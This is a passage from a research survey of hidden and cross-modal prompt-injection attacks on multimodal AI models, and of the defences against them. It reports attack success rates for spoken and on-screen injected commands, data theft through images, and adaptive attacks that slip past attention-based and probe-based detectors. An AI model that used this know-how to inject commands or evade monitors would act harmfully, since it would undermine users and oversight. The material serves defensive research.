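In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added speech, on-screen text or both to videos. The added message named a wrong answer to a question about what the video showed or what could be heard in it. The table gives the share of questions on which the model chose that answer.

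| Model | Question about | Speech only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Picture | 24.3% | 50.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Sound | 34.9% | 46.2% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Picture | 0.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Sound | 6.7% | 12.2% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Picture | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sound | 1.7% | 2.6% | 5.7% |

Combining speech and text made the attack much stronger on the Qwen model. On the two Gemini models, it helped only with questions about sound. The attack was generally weaker when the speech and text named different wrong answers.

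The Gemini models were less resistant on WorldSense, a harder multiple-choice test. Speech alone raised the share of answers matching the attacker's choice from 10% to 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 10% to 43% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On-screen text alone raised it to 41% and 57%, respectively.

These were misleading statements rather than commands, and the attacker had to know what the user would ask in order to name a plausible wrong answer. Another experiment was closer to an injected instruction. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B received two still camera pictures and a spoken request, and had to choose one of ten tasks for a robot, though no robot carried them out. Without an attack, it chose correctly 90% of the time. When the researchers added speech requesting a different task, it chose that task in 25% of 200 trials. When they also added matching text to one of the pictures, the figure rose to 70%.

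The speech in the main tests was loud and repeated throughout the video. In a separate study, 16 people listened for added speech at different volumes. At the lowest volume, they missed it in 77% of ratings, but it raised the share of wrong answers matching the attacker's choice on WorldSense only from 18.3% to 21.9%. At a volume that raised this share to 32.3%, they noticed the speech in 70% of ratings. Chen and Ghadiyaram didn't test whether people would overlook the on-screen text, so their results show that sound and picture can reinforce each other, but not that they can do so when both are hidden.

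### How the evidence compares

There is good evidence, including from closed models, that models follow readable or audible instructions in all three media. The evidence varies more between media for attacks designed to escape notice.

| Type of evidence | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation without words that steers the model towards a chosen response | Three open models, with little effect on GPT-4o | 13 open models and three commercial agents | Inferred from images; the direct test caused only delay |
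| Hidden attack on a finished product | Image shrinking, on Google products and Genspark | Commands by ultrasound, mainly on older voice assistants | Inferred from images |
| Tests of whether people notice | Pathade's study, with results that are hard to reconcile | Several listening studies, but none of AudioHijack | None for on-screen text in the studies above |

The evidence that perturbations work is strongest for audio. AudioHijack's recordings worked on commercial agents, although all of these belonged to model families with published parameters. The calendar attack, which used an ordinary-looking picture to steal data, is the clearest case of a hidden instruction causing harm through a finished product. That attack relied on readable text, so it provides little evidence of how well self-interpreting images would work against the same products.

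A convincing test for video would run an altered file through a platform's normal compression and an assistant's own frame selection. It would also show the same file to people who weren't looking for anything unusual. *FCMBench-Video* comes closest on the technical side, but its instruction is a sheet of text held up to the camera.

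## What media forensics can detect

A service can check a file with forensic software before passing it to a model. Developers created most kinds of forensic tool before multimodal assistants existed, to solve other problems.

| Kind of tool | What it looks for | Bearing on hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Steganalysis | Statistical traces of a concealed message | Direct for steganography, possible for perturbations |
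| Edit detection | Cuts, joins and pasted material | Some, if the attacker altered an existing file |
| Synthetic-media detection | Voices, faces or scenes that AI generated | Little, since a genuine recording can carry an attack |
| Provenance records and watermarks | Where a file came from | Only through what is known about the source |

Edit detection relies on inconsistencies within a file. A pasted passage may differ from its surroundings in background noise, echo or compression history. An attacker who alters 15 seconds of a long podcast might leave such a mismatch. But producers routinely cut and clean up podcasts, so signs of editing are a weak reason for suspicion. If the attacker made the whole recording, it may not contain any joins.

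Synthetic media detectors test whether a machine generated a voice or picture, so they can miss a perturbation added to a real person's speech and can flag harmless videos that have a synthetic narrator. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that perturbations, which change individual pixels, resemble steganography more than forgery. Steganalysis is therefore the closest match among media forensics tools.

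### How steganalysis works

In July 2018, a General Electric employee emailed himself a picture of a sunset. The picture appeared harmless to the company's intrusion detection system but concealed 40 Excel and MATLAB files (Vlasov, 2019, *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*). Steganalysis, which is meant for cases like this, usually takes three steps.

The analyst collects ordinary files and hides a message in a copy of each. The clean files show which statistical patterns are normal, and the altered copies show how a particular hiding method disturbs them.

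**Extract features.** The disturbance is tiny compared with the content of a picture, so the software first removes most of the content. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the error, or residual. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, use a standard filter that amounts to:

residual = ½ × (sum of the four side neighbours) − ¼ × (sum of the four corner neighbours) − pixel

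In a plain area where every pixel has the value 100, the residual is 200 − 100 − 100 = 0. If someone raises the middle pixel to 101, the residual becomes −1, even though the change is invisible in the picture. Real pictures contain noise, so the software has to summarise the residuals of many thousands of pixels.

**Classify.** A program trained on both sets of files gives each new file a score, and scores above a threshold count as detections. Researchers often report the average of the two error rates:

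error = ½ × (share of clean files flagged + share of altered files missed)

Guessing gives an error of 50%. In a test with equal numbers of clean and altered files, it also gives an accuracy of 50%.

### Recent results for audio and video

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DASM*, tested a detector on internet phone calls using four hiding methods, each altering a different part of the compressed speech. The embedding rate measures how much hidden data each method puts in the speech.

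| Embedding rate | Quantisation indices | Pitch parameters | Least significant bits | Huffman codes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 52.1% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 78.1% |
| 0.3 | 84.2% | 65.7% | 95.7% | 99.5% | 86.3% |
| 0.5 | 93.7% | 82.4% | 96.7% | 99.4% | 93.1% |

At the lightest load, the detector caught two of the four methods almost every time but did little better than guessing on messages in the pitch parameters, so the average accuracy doesn't describe any of the four well. A sender who knew these results would choose the pitch parameters and a light load.

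Detectors designed for one method can do better. *Hierarchical Graph Neural Network for Compressed Speech Steganalysis* (2025) reports 95% accuracy on ten-second clips at the lowest embedding rate tested, against a method that also alters quantisation indices. The detector missed 80 of 1,583 altered clips and flagged 72 of 1,583 clean ones. This 4.5% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for a service where nearly every file is clean.

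For video, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Based on CU Block Structure Gradients and IPM Mapping*, examined messages hidden in the way a compressed video divides its frames into blocks. A video encoder normally chooses the division with the lowest cost:

cost = distortion + λ × bits needed

Here λ sets the balance between picture quality and file size. To hide data, the sender makes the encoder choose other divisions, which are slightly worse by this measure. The detector looks for unusual block boundaries and for related changes in how the encoder predicts each block's contents.

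It correctly identified 86% to 95% of high-definition clips at the lightest load and a medium compression setting, depending on the hiding method. Three earlier detectors, designed to find other traces, scored between 49% and 52% on the same clips. The new detector's figures may be somewhat high because clips of the same scene could appear in both the training and testing groups. The researchers cut 31 high-definition sequences into 760 clips and divided them at random between the two.

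The result is useful for detecting espionage and data smuggling but has little bearing on AI assistants, because a video-language model receives decoded frames, not the block divisions in the compressed file. A platform that re-encodes an upload also chooses new divisions, which would probably destroy the hidden message and the evidence of it.

A detector can also achieve high accuracy for the wrong reason. In *Evaluating Multimodal Steganalysis for Split-Payload Audiovisual Steganography*, Paudel, Jha and Parakh (2026) split messages between the audio and video tracks of short clips of actors speaking. Detectors that examined only one track scored exactly 50%. A detector that examined both scored 93.6%, which seemed to show that combining the tracks helps.

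The researchers then replaced the sound with silence, and the score stayed almost the same, at 93.5%. When they blanked the picture instead, the score fell to 50%, so the joint detector had been using the picture alone. All 153 altered clips it missed showed the same person, one of only three in the test. The researchers therefore suspect that it had learned something about the speakers' appearance rather than about the hidden data.

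Paudel and colleagues still conclude that splitting a message helps it escape detection, but their results only weakly support this. If the picture was enough for one detector to score 93.5%, the video-only detector may have scored 50% because its training failed, rather than because the video contained nothing to detect.

Hiding methods are improving too. *Style as Cover* (2026) describes a method that hides one picture inside another while changing the second picture's artistic style. Two standard detectors scored 51.0% and 51.5% on the resulting images, compared with more than 60% on most earlier methods of hiding a whole picture.

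### Unfamiliar cameras, codecs and hiding methods

A detector learns what is normal from its training files. Cameras, editing programs and codecs (the software that compresses media) all leave statistical patterns, which can be stronger than the trace of a message. For example, softening a picture makes neighbouring residuals more alike, while sharpening it pushes them in opposite directions. A detector may therefore misjudge files whose source or processing differs from that of its training files, a problem researchers call cover-source mismatch.

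Abecidan and colleagues measured how a detector's error depends on its training pictures, using photographs that three Flickr users had taken with different cameras. When they trained the detector on pictures from the same user, its error was between 1% and 3%. When they trained it on other pictures that they had compressed with the same settings but not edited in the same way, the error rose by 30 to 45 percentage points. For one camera, this left the detector close to guessing.

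To correct for this, the researchers imitated the unknown editing, using 500 unlabelled pictures from the same source, and trained a new detector on the imitation. This cut the increase to 6–9 points for two of the cameras and 24–27 for the third. They assumed that all 500 pictures had gone through the same processing and that the analyst knew the hiding method. An assistant that receives one voice note from a stranger has neither a set of files processed the same way nor information about the hiding method.

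Unfamiliar hiding methods cause similar problems. Zhou and colleagues also tested an older detector, SS-QCCN, whose features describe changes to quantisation indices. It detected the method that alters those indices with 92% accuracy, but scored between 48% and 51% on the other three. More examples would not have helped, because the researchers had trained it on all four methods and its features didn't capture the traces left by the other three. They tested their own detector only on methods included in its training and left unknown methods to future work.

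In the video study, Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on high-definition clips that used two hiding methods and tested them on lower-resolution clips that used two others. Their own detector performed best, and two of the four networks they compared it with were close to chance in most conditions.

### The square-root law

A longer recording has room for a longer message, but it also gives the analyst more data. Under the square-root law, the length of the message a sender can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square root of the carrier's size. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of a carrier four times longer, which can hold only twice as much at the same risk.

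The relative entropy described earlier explains why. In that example, raising the share of odd measurements from 50% to 60% gave the warden about 0.029 bits of evidence per measurement. Raising it only to 51% gives about 0.00029 bits, so a tenth of the change leaves a hundredth of the evidence. If a message of length m is spread evenly over N independent measurements, the change to each is proportional to m/N, and the total is roughly:

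evidence ≈ N × c × (m/N)² = c × m²/N

The constant c depends on the carrier and the hiding method. If N grows 100-fold, the sender can increase m only tenfold without increasing the evidence. The longer recording then holds a tenth as much hidden data per minute.

Experiments support the law for pictures. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) found close agreement with it under four kinds of steganalysis. Vlasov repeated the work 11 years later on two large sets of images, using newer hiding and detection methods, and the law still appeared to hold. Capacity may grow slightly faster with modern methods, in proportion to √N × log N.

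The law has exceptions and practical limits:

- Content matters as well as size. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that a plain picture is a much less secure carrier than a textured one, and that the law is not usable as it stands.
- Some theoretical models allow the safe message to grow in direct proportion to the carrier. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes the difference mainly to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.
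- A sender with many pictures can choose the best ones. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, report earlier experiments in which the safe total grew roughly as n^0.85 for n pictures. At that rate, 100 times as many pictures could hold about 50 times as much.

The faster growth in the last case apparently comes from pictures whose detection scores barely change when someone hides data in them. The sender uses a detector to find these pictures and hides more of the message in them. Dworetzky and Fridrich found that the sender's advantage generally shrinks if the warden uses a different detector from the sender's, even a worse one.

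None of this sets a limit on adversarial perturbations. The law relates the number of hidden bits to the risk of detection, but a perturbation may contain no recoverable bits, and its success depends on how the model responds. A perturbation that makes an assistant send an email doesn't need to grow with the length of the recording, at least not in the way that a longer message would. Longer recordings did weaken AudioHijack's fixed 15-second alteration, but that limits the attack's effectiveness rather than its ability to escape detection.

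The law would offer limited protection even if attackers did use steganography. It restricts how densely a sender can hide data in a carrier, but a longer carrier can still hold more in total, and an instruction of 100 characters takes only 800 bits in ordinary text encoding.

### Using steganalysis on perturbations

The law doesn't apply to perturbations, but detectors designed for hidden messages can sometimes find them. A perturbation disturbs the relationships between neighbouring pixels, and the features these detectors use can pick this up. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* used this idea in a proof of concept against one common method of making perturbations. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) enhanced the standard features and reported accurate detection of several kinds of perturbation.

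That second paper also argues that attackers can't directly apply a known technique for fooling detectors, because its detector is not a neural network. An attacker could still look for changes that leave the features undisturbed, or develop the attack on an imitation of the detector.

Both papers study pictures that fool image classifiers. Cover-source mismatch is likely to affect these detectors too. AudioHijack's echo-like changes make detection harder still, because clean recordings also contain echo and a model of normal audio has to allow for it. Chen and colleagues didn't test a steganalysis detector as a defence, so its performance on their recordings is unknown.

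### Distorting a recording and comparing the results

Another kind of detector tests how the model reacts, so it doesn't need a statistical description of clean media. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) presents one for speech recognisers. It rests on the idea that a perturbation is finely adjusted and therefore more fragile than ordinary speech. If the software distorts a recording slightly, the recogniser should still transcribe ordinary speech in much the same way, but it may no longer output an attacker's chosen sentence.

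For a recording x, a distortion g and a recogniser C, WaveGuard flags the recording if:

difference between C(x) and C(g(x)) > t

The threshold t sets how much the two transcripts may differ. The difference is the character error rate, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. For example, turning "meet at noon" into "meet at nine" takes three changes in 12 characters, a rate of 0.25.

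Hussain and colleagues report that most of the distortions they tried, at suitable settings, reliably separated clean recordings from those made by four published attacks. One of the four was the version of Qin and colleagues' masked attack meant for playback in a room.

They also tested an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and prepares the recording to get past it. This test matters because other researchers had designed adaptive attacks that fooled an earlier detector every time. That detector compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript.

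Two of WaveGuard's distortions were harder to get around than plain compression and filtering, even when the attacker knew everything about the system. One was linear predictive coding, which describes speech with a compact model of how the voice produces it. The other reduced the recording to a mel spectrogram, which represents pitch roughly as people hear it, and rebuilt the sound from that. Both discard much of the fine detail in the waveform and keep what matters for understanding speech.

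#### The test against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues adapted WaveGuard for audio-language models. They had to change how it measures disagreement, because a speech recogniser has one correct transcript, while an assistant can word a good answer in many ways. Their version compares logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it picks one.

The researchers tried four distortions with the recommended settings: reducing the precision of the measurements, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding. The area under the curve (AUC) was below 0.6 for all four.

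AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a detector ranks files by suspicion. It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three altered files score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The altered file has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The curve plots the share of altered files caught against the share of clean files wrongly flagged as the threshold changes, so AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold.

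An AUC below 0.6 is close to useless for screening files. Chen and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, the distortions don't remove echo-like changes, so the attack still works on the distorted copy and there is little disagreement to detect. Second, logits are unstable. If distorting a clean recording also shifts them noticeably, a shift is no longer evidence of an attack.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Better distortions might help if echo is the problem, but if logits are the problem, the detector needs another way to compare answers, such as checking whether both lead to the same action. Linear predictive coding failed here even though it had been one of WaveGuard's two strongest distortions. The researchers didn't report a test of the other one, the mel spectrogram.

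### Cleaning every file

A service can also skip detection and clean every file, in the hope of destroying any attack. *De-AntiFake* (2025) divides audio cleaning methods into two families. Transformation methods filter, compress or smooth the sound. Reconstruction methods use a generative model to rebuild a clean version, often by adding noise and then removing it along with the perturbation. The paper calls transformation methods easy to use but ineffective. It adds that most cleaning methods were made for classification tasks, such as recognising a speaker, which are simpler than producing an open-ended answer.

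Results for audio-language models depend heavily on the test. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* found that encoding and decoding the sound with EnCodec, a neural audio codec, stopped almost all of the paper's targeted attacks. Noise reduction at full strength stopped the attack entirely when a phone had recorded the sound from a loudspeaker, but the attack still succeeded 70% of the time with the original file. At lower strengths, noise reduction failed.

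These attacks were not designed to survive cleaning. The same paper warns that an attacker who knows about a cleaning step can work around it, and shows this for one simple transformation. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) demonstrates attacks that survive lossy compression, so a service can't rely on compression to stop an attacker who adapts to it.

Cleaning is more dependable against true steganography. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) considers a warden who adds noise to everything that passes. If no secret key protects the message, the number of errors needed to ruin it grows no faster than the square root of the carrier's length, so spreading a message over a larger carrier makes it more fragile. Steganography is the lesser problem for assistants, however, because they are unlikely to decode such messages.

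Cleaning also degrades ordinary users' files. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) uses the mildest setting for several of its methods because lighter cleaning degrades the recording less. Stronger cleaning may remove more of an attack, but it also removes more of the voice. A codec that works well on speech might distort birdsong that a user wants to identify, and heavy compression can make small print in pictures illegible.

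No cleaning method can be expected to remove readable text or clear speech, because a good one preserves both. The fake notices and foreign-language commands described earlier would pass through intact.

### Provenance records and watermarks

Provenance records document a file's history. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program that follows the standard can attach a record of what created the file and what changes the program made. The record includes a digital signature and a hash, which is a short value calculated from the file's contents. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the hash no longer matches the contents.

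This would expose an attacker who doctored a signed podcast and left the old record in place. But the attacker could delete the record. Its absence would not be suspicious, because many files never had one and many platforms remove these records from uploads.

A valid record doesn't guarantee that a file is free of hidden instructions either. The signature shows who vouches for the file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. An attacker who makes a video can sign it, and everything in the record may be true. If a participant plays a doctored sound during a meeting, the organiser's software can correctly certify the recording with the attack inside it.

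Provenance records are more useful when a service has reason to trust particular sources. For example, a company could allow an assistant to process only recordings signed by the company's own equipment. That would exclude strangers' files, including the online videos and voice notes that people most want assistants to handle.

A watermark puts the identifying signal in the sound or picture, where it is harder to remove than an attached record. Google's SynthID, for example, marks media generated by Google's AI tools so that a matching detector can recognise it. The mark can show that a particular tool made a clip, but not why someone made it or how it will affect a model. A detector may therefore flag a harmless AI-generated advertisement, and it will find no mark in a genuine recording with an added perturbation.

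Watermarks also complicate steganalysis. They are deliberate changes that people don't notice, so a detector that flags any concealed signal may flag them too. A service that rejected every flagged file could reject media because of a watermark its makers had added to label it honestly.

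## Defences that watch or steer the model

Developers can also defend the model itself by warning it about hidden instructions, checking its answers, monitoring its internal activity while it processes a recording, or changing how it works. Most defences of the last two kinds need access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a closed model through an API usually can't add them.

### Warnings in the prompt

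The easiest defence is to warn the model that an attack may be coming. Chen and colleagues gave Voxtral-Mini a prompt with examples of normal and injected inputs, showing it how to keep to the user's request. They tested it on AudioHijack recordings that had been made to attack the model without this prompt. The attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for every type of misbehaviour except refusing requests and giving phishing links.

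This poor result is probably due in part to the altered recording, which draws the model's attention away from the text, including the warning. The examples may also help little against a perturbation, because it contains no sentence for the model to recognise as a command.

Warning a model about injected commands can make it more likely to obey them. Lu and colleagues tested two warnings on Kimi-Audio, an open audio-language model, using recordings with an audible injected command. Without a warning, the model carried out the command in 12.6% of cases. A general warning about prompt injection raised this to 27.9% and reduced the share of users' questions that the model answered correctly from 45.6% to 7.5%. An instruction to ignore any commands in the recording raised the rate of obeyed commands to 28.0%. The researchers suspect that warnings draw the model's attention to the injected command.

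The effect varies by model and medium. In the same study, the general warning cut obedience to text in images from 25.1% to 10.7%. Hong and colleagues tried similar warnings on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. The general warning made the smaller model slightly safer against spoken commands and the larger model slightly less safe, and it made both more likely to obey text in videos.

### Asking the model to review its answer

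Chen and colleagues also had Voxtral-Mini compare its own answer with the user's request and report any mismatch. This caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of the answers about clean recordings.

The review was better at catching openly malicious answers. It missed almost every case where the attack made the model refuse a request or claim that it couldn't hear the recording, because assistants sometimes have good reason to give such answers. The reviewer is also the same model that the attack has just misled. If the assistant can use tools, the review has to happen before a tool call runs, since flagging an email after it's sent doesn't help.

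### Hiding part of the recording

Another test hides some of the audio tokens and measures how much the model's predictions change. It resembles WaveGuard, but it removes tokens instead of distorting the sound. If P is the model's prediction for the next token with the whole recording and M is its prediction with some tokens hidden, the score is the relative entropy between them, added up in both directions:

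score = D(P ‖ M) + D(M ‖ P)

Chen and colleagues tried to detect attacks by hiding some of a recording's tokens and measuring how the model's predictions changed. They reasoned that an attack depends on a delicate pattern, so the predictions should change differently for attacked recordings than for clean ones. The test's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how many tokens they hid, compared with below 0.6 for WaveGuard's distortions. At the threshold where false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, the test still misclassified 21% to 36% of recordings.

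Hiding fewer tokens worked better. The researchers think the altered audio makes the model so confident that missing tokens have less effect. Hiding many tokens probably also changes the predictions for clean recordings, which would make clean and altered recordings harder to tell apart.

### Watching where the model's attention goes

The most successful defence in the AudioHijack study looks for the shift in attention that the attack causes. A language model calculates attention many times over, in separate units called heads, which are spread through its layers. For each head, Chen and colleagues computed:

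deviation = attention to the recording − attention to the user's request

They reduced the resulting list of numbers to a few dimensions and trained a simple classifier to separate clean recordings from altered ones. The classifier caught 93% of the altered recordings (its recall), and 98% of the recordings it flagged were altered (its precision).

This did well because it measures something the attack relies on, whereas a trace in the sound may be a by-product that the attacker can remove without weakening the attack.

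The researchers then tested the classifier against an adaptive attacker, who knew about it and prepared recordings that drew less attention. Precision fell to 90% and recall to 69%, so the share of attacks that escaped detection rose from 7% to 31%. Avoiding detection reduced the attack's own success rate only slightly in this test, by at most 10 percentage points.

### ARGUS

Attention patterns show which part of the input influences the model. ARGUS, a defence built by Lu and colleagues, relies on the model's internal activity also showing whose instruction it is following.

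#### The benchmark

They first built the benchmark that Hong and colleagues later used for the attacks described earlier. In each case, the command appears beside a picture or in a clip of text or speech inserted at the beginning, middle or end of a video or recording. Each case also includes a user's question and its correct answer.

The commands differ between stages. The researchers used a broad collection of general instructions for training, language exercises for validation, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and a command to print a random string for the final test. They kept the users' questions and the media similar throughout because they assumed that a developer knows roughly what users will ask but not how attackers will behave.

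#### Whose instruction the model is following

As a model works, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property from those numbers. Lu and colleagues gave models an input with an injected command, followed either by the answer the user wanted or by the answer the attacker wanted. They recorded the activations and trained a probe for each layer:

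p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability that the model is following the attacker. The probes were almost 100% accurate at most layers in tests on Qwen2-VL-7B for images and video and Kimi-Audio-7B for sound.

A probe can be accurate because it detects something that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. To rule this out, the researchers pushed the models' activations along the direction the probe had found while the models were answering. Pushing one way made the models follow users more often, and pushing the other way made them follow attackers more often. The effect was strongest in layers 8 to 18. Unlike the probes' accuracy, these results show that the direction affects what the models do.

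Pushing too hard made the answers worse. Even at the same strength, some directions did more damage than others. But the researchers could choose among directions because they found at least two, at right angles to each other, that separated the two behaviours with more than 95% accuracy.

#### The three stages

ARGUS works in three stages:

1. As the model starts its answer, a probe in the early layers checks whether the input contains an injected instruction. If it finds none, the model answers normally.
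2. If the probe does find one, ARGUS pushes the activations in the middle layers towards the user's instruction, along directions chosen to keep the answers correct.
3. At the end of the answer, another probe checks whether the model still followed the attacker. If so, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal.

The push has a fixed strength for the first token. After that, ARGUS applies only as much as it needs:

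strength = max(0, (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

The numerator is the gap between the probe's current score and a target score of −τ, which is typical of a model following its user. If the target is −2 and the current score is 3, which suggests the model is following the attacker, ARGUS lowers the score by 5. If the score is already −4, ARGUS doesn't change it. Dividing by ‖w‖² converts the change in score into a change in the activations.

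| | Image | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected command carried out, no defence | 25.1% | 28.2% | 12.6% |
| Injected command carried out, with ARGUS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| User's question answered correctly during an attack, no defence | 30.9% | 25.4% | 45.6% |
| User's question answered correctly during an attack, with ARGUS | 46.3% | 37.8% | 58.0% |
| User's question answered correctly with clean media, no defence | 49.6% | 37.6% | 65.7% |

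ARGUS stopped the model from following almost all the injected commands and restored much of the accuracy lost to the attacks. It added only 3 to 6 milliseconds per question. Using an AI editor to remove the injected text worked slightly better on images, but took 13 seconds per image and almost ten minutes per video.

Some of the protection on images came from refusals. When the researchers removed the final check, the model carried out 4.3% of the injected commands.

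#### How far the results extend

The benchmark tests commands that anyone would notice on looking at the pictures or playing the recordings. It doesn't show whether ARGUS would detect or counteract a perturbation such as AudioHijack's. The models were open and fairly small, and every test case used the same command apart from the random string. The attackers also made no attempt to get around the defence.

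Hong and colleagues, who developed a rival defence, tested ARGUS on the two Qwen2.5-Omni models. It again blocked almost every attack in the original test. But on the smaller model, only 33% of answers about attacked recordings were correct with ARGUS, compared with 61% for clean recordings without a defence. ARGUS preserved accuracy much better for questions about pictures and videos.

To find out why, they compared the model's predictions when the injected speech was present and when silence replaced it. The undefended model scored 6.26 and the model with ARGUS scored 5.15, on a scale where zero means the speech made no difference. The speech was still distorting the model's answers even though ARGUS had stopped the model from obeying it.

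In another test, which used 75 different commands instead of one, the larger model carried out 6.7% of spoken commands with ARGUS, compared with 52.5% without a defence. This is a large improvement, though well short of the near-perfect result with the single command.

### What a probe may have learned instead

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, show that a probe can score very well for the wrong reason. They took screenshots from recorded web tasks and, in each task, placed a banner with a malicious instruction over one screenshot. They then trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations to distinguish the steps with a banner from clean steps. The probe's AUC was 0.998.

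They then used the same probe and changed the banner's text while keeping its position, font and colour. One version had no text.

| Banner | AUC against clean screenshots | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured block without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't distinguish malicious instructions from gibberish. It had apparently learned to detect a banner with writing on it, which was enough to separate the clean screenshots from the others because no clean screenshot had one. The 0.718 for harmless instructions means that the meaning of the text may also have mattered, but the researchers used only five such instructions.

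They found a similar problem with commands placed in a page's underlying text or in the results of a tool. The probe's AUC was 0.705 for the first and 0.771 for the second, while a classifier given only four numbers, such as the prompt's length and the step's position in the task, scored 1.000. One of those numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. A real service would not have the clean version, so the classifier is useless as a detector. However, its perfect score shows that the test could be passed without any information about what the added text said.

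The study is small, with one main model and 20 test tasks. The uncertainty range for the 0.489 is 0.33 to 0.65, so a modest ability to recognise malicious text remains possible. The gibberish also kept some of the typographic style of the malicious banners.

The criticism applies most directly to the first stage of ARGUS, a probe that Lu and colleagues trained on clean and injected media. Every injected item had an extra block of text, clip or voice, so the probe's near-perfect accuracy could come from detecting the addition itself. A better test would include pictures with harmless captions, videos with title cards and recordings in which a second person speaks.

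The probe that detects whose instruction the model is following is less prone to this problem, because both groups used the same media and steering experiments confirmed that the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour. But the answers still differed between the groups, so the probe may partly have learned the kind of answer that usually follows a user's question about a picture or recording. It wasn't just measuring answer length, since its accuracy held up on new attacker tasks with one-word answers.

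Hong and colleagues found signs of such a problem when they applied the ARGUS filter, which reuses this probe, to answers to ordinary maths questions with no injected command. The version trained on images rejected 83% of the answers, and the version trained on audio rejected 96%. These figures may overstate what users would experience, because Lu and colleagues describe the filter as running only if the first stage has flagged the input, whereas Hong and colleagues report these rejections in cases where the steering never started.

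### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train the model to withstand attacks, instead of adding probes to a finished model. The usual method against perturbations is adversarial training. The developer searches for the small change to an input that does the most damage, adjusts the model so that it still answers correctly, and repeats.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes a defence in which researchers retrain only the vision encoder, once, and swap it into a model such as LLaVA. This takes less compute than retraining the whole multimodal model for each task. Many vision-language models use the same encoder, CLIP, so the approach could be widely useful. But an encoder trained this way can perform worse on ordinary pictures, according to the survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

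Training can also teach the model to follow the user when the media contains a competing command. Lu and colleagues included one such method for comparison. It reduced the rate at which the model obeyed competing commands to between 1.4% and 2.3%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 49.6% to 40.7%.

ERASE, a method from Hong and colleagues, tries to avoid this loss. During training, they cover the injected command with a white patch, silence or black frames. One copy of the model stays unchanged and receives the covered version. A second copy receives the attacked version and learns to make the same predictions. This teaches it to answer as though the command were absent while still using everything else in the file. After training, the second copy can be used without locating or covering commands.

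The table compares several defences on the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model with audio. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are other training methods, both developed for injections in text.

| Defence | Injected command carried out | Correct answers during an attack | Correct answers with clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 25.9% | 60.6% |
| Random noise | 0.0% | 33.7% | 34.5% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 33.1% | 59.4% |
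| Meta-SecAlign | 0.0% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| SecOPD | 0.0% | 58.5% | 59.4% |
| ERASE | 0.0% | 60.1% | 61.2% |

ERASE also worked against the 75 varied commands, with the models fully carrying out no more than 0.2% of them in any medium. SecOPD did almost as well in most tests and slightly better on audio with the larger model.

However, training ERASE requires separating the injected command from the rest of the file. This is easy when the command is an inserted clip, but AudioHijack alters the same seconds of sound as the speech or music the user cares about, so silencing its changes would silence the recording too. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested ERASE on such mixed content or against adaptive attackers.

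### SPIRIT

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, describe a defence against perturbations in speech that changes a model's activations without retraining it. They start from the hypothesis that such attacks work through a limited number of neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, that are unusually sensitive to noise. To find them, they process a clean recording and an attacked version of it, and measure how much each neuron's activation changes on average:

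sensitivity = average of |activation with the attack − activation without it|

They then alter the most sensitive neurons. The best method was patching, which replaces a neuron's activation with the one that a clean version of the recording would produce. They also tried setting the activations to zero and adding a constant to them.

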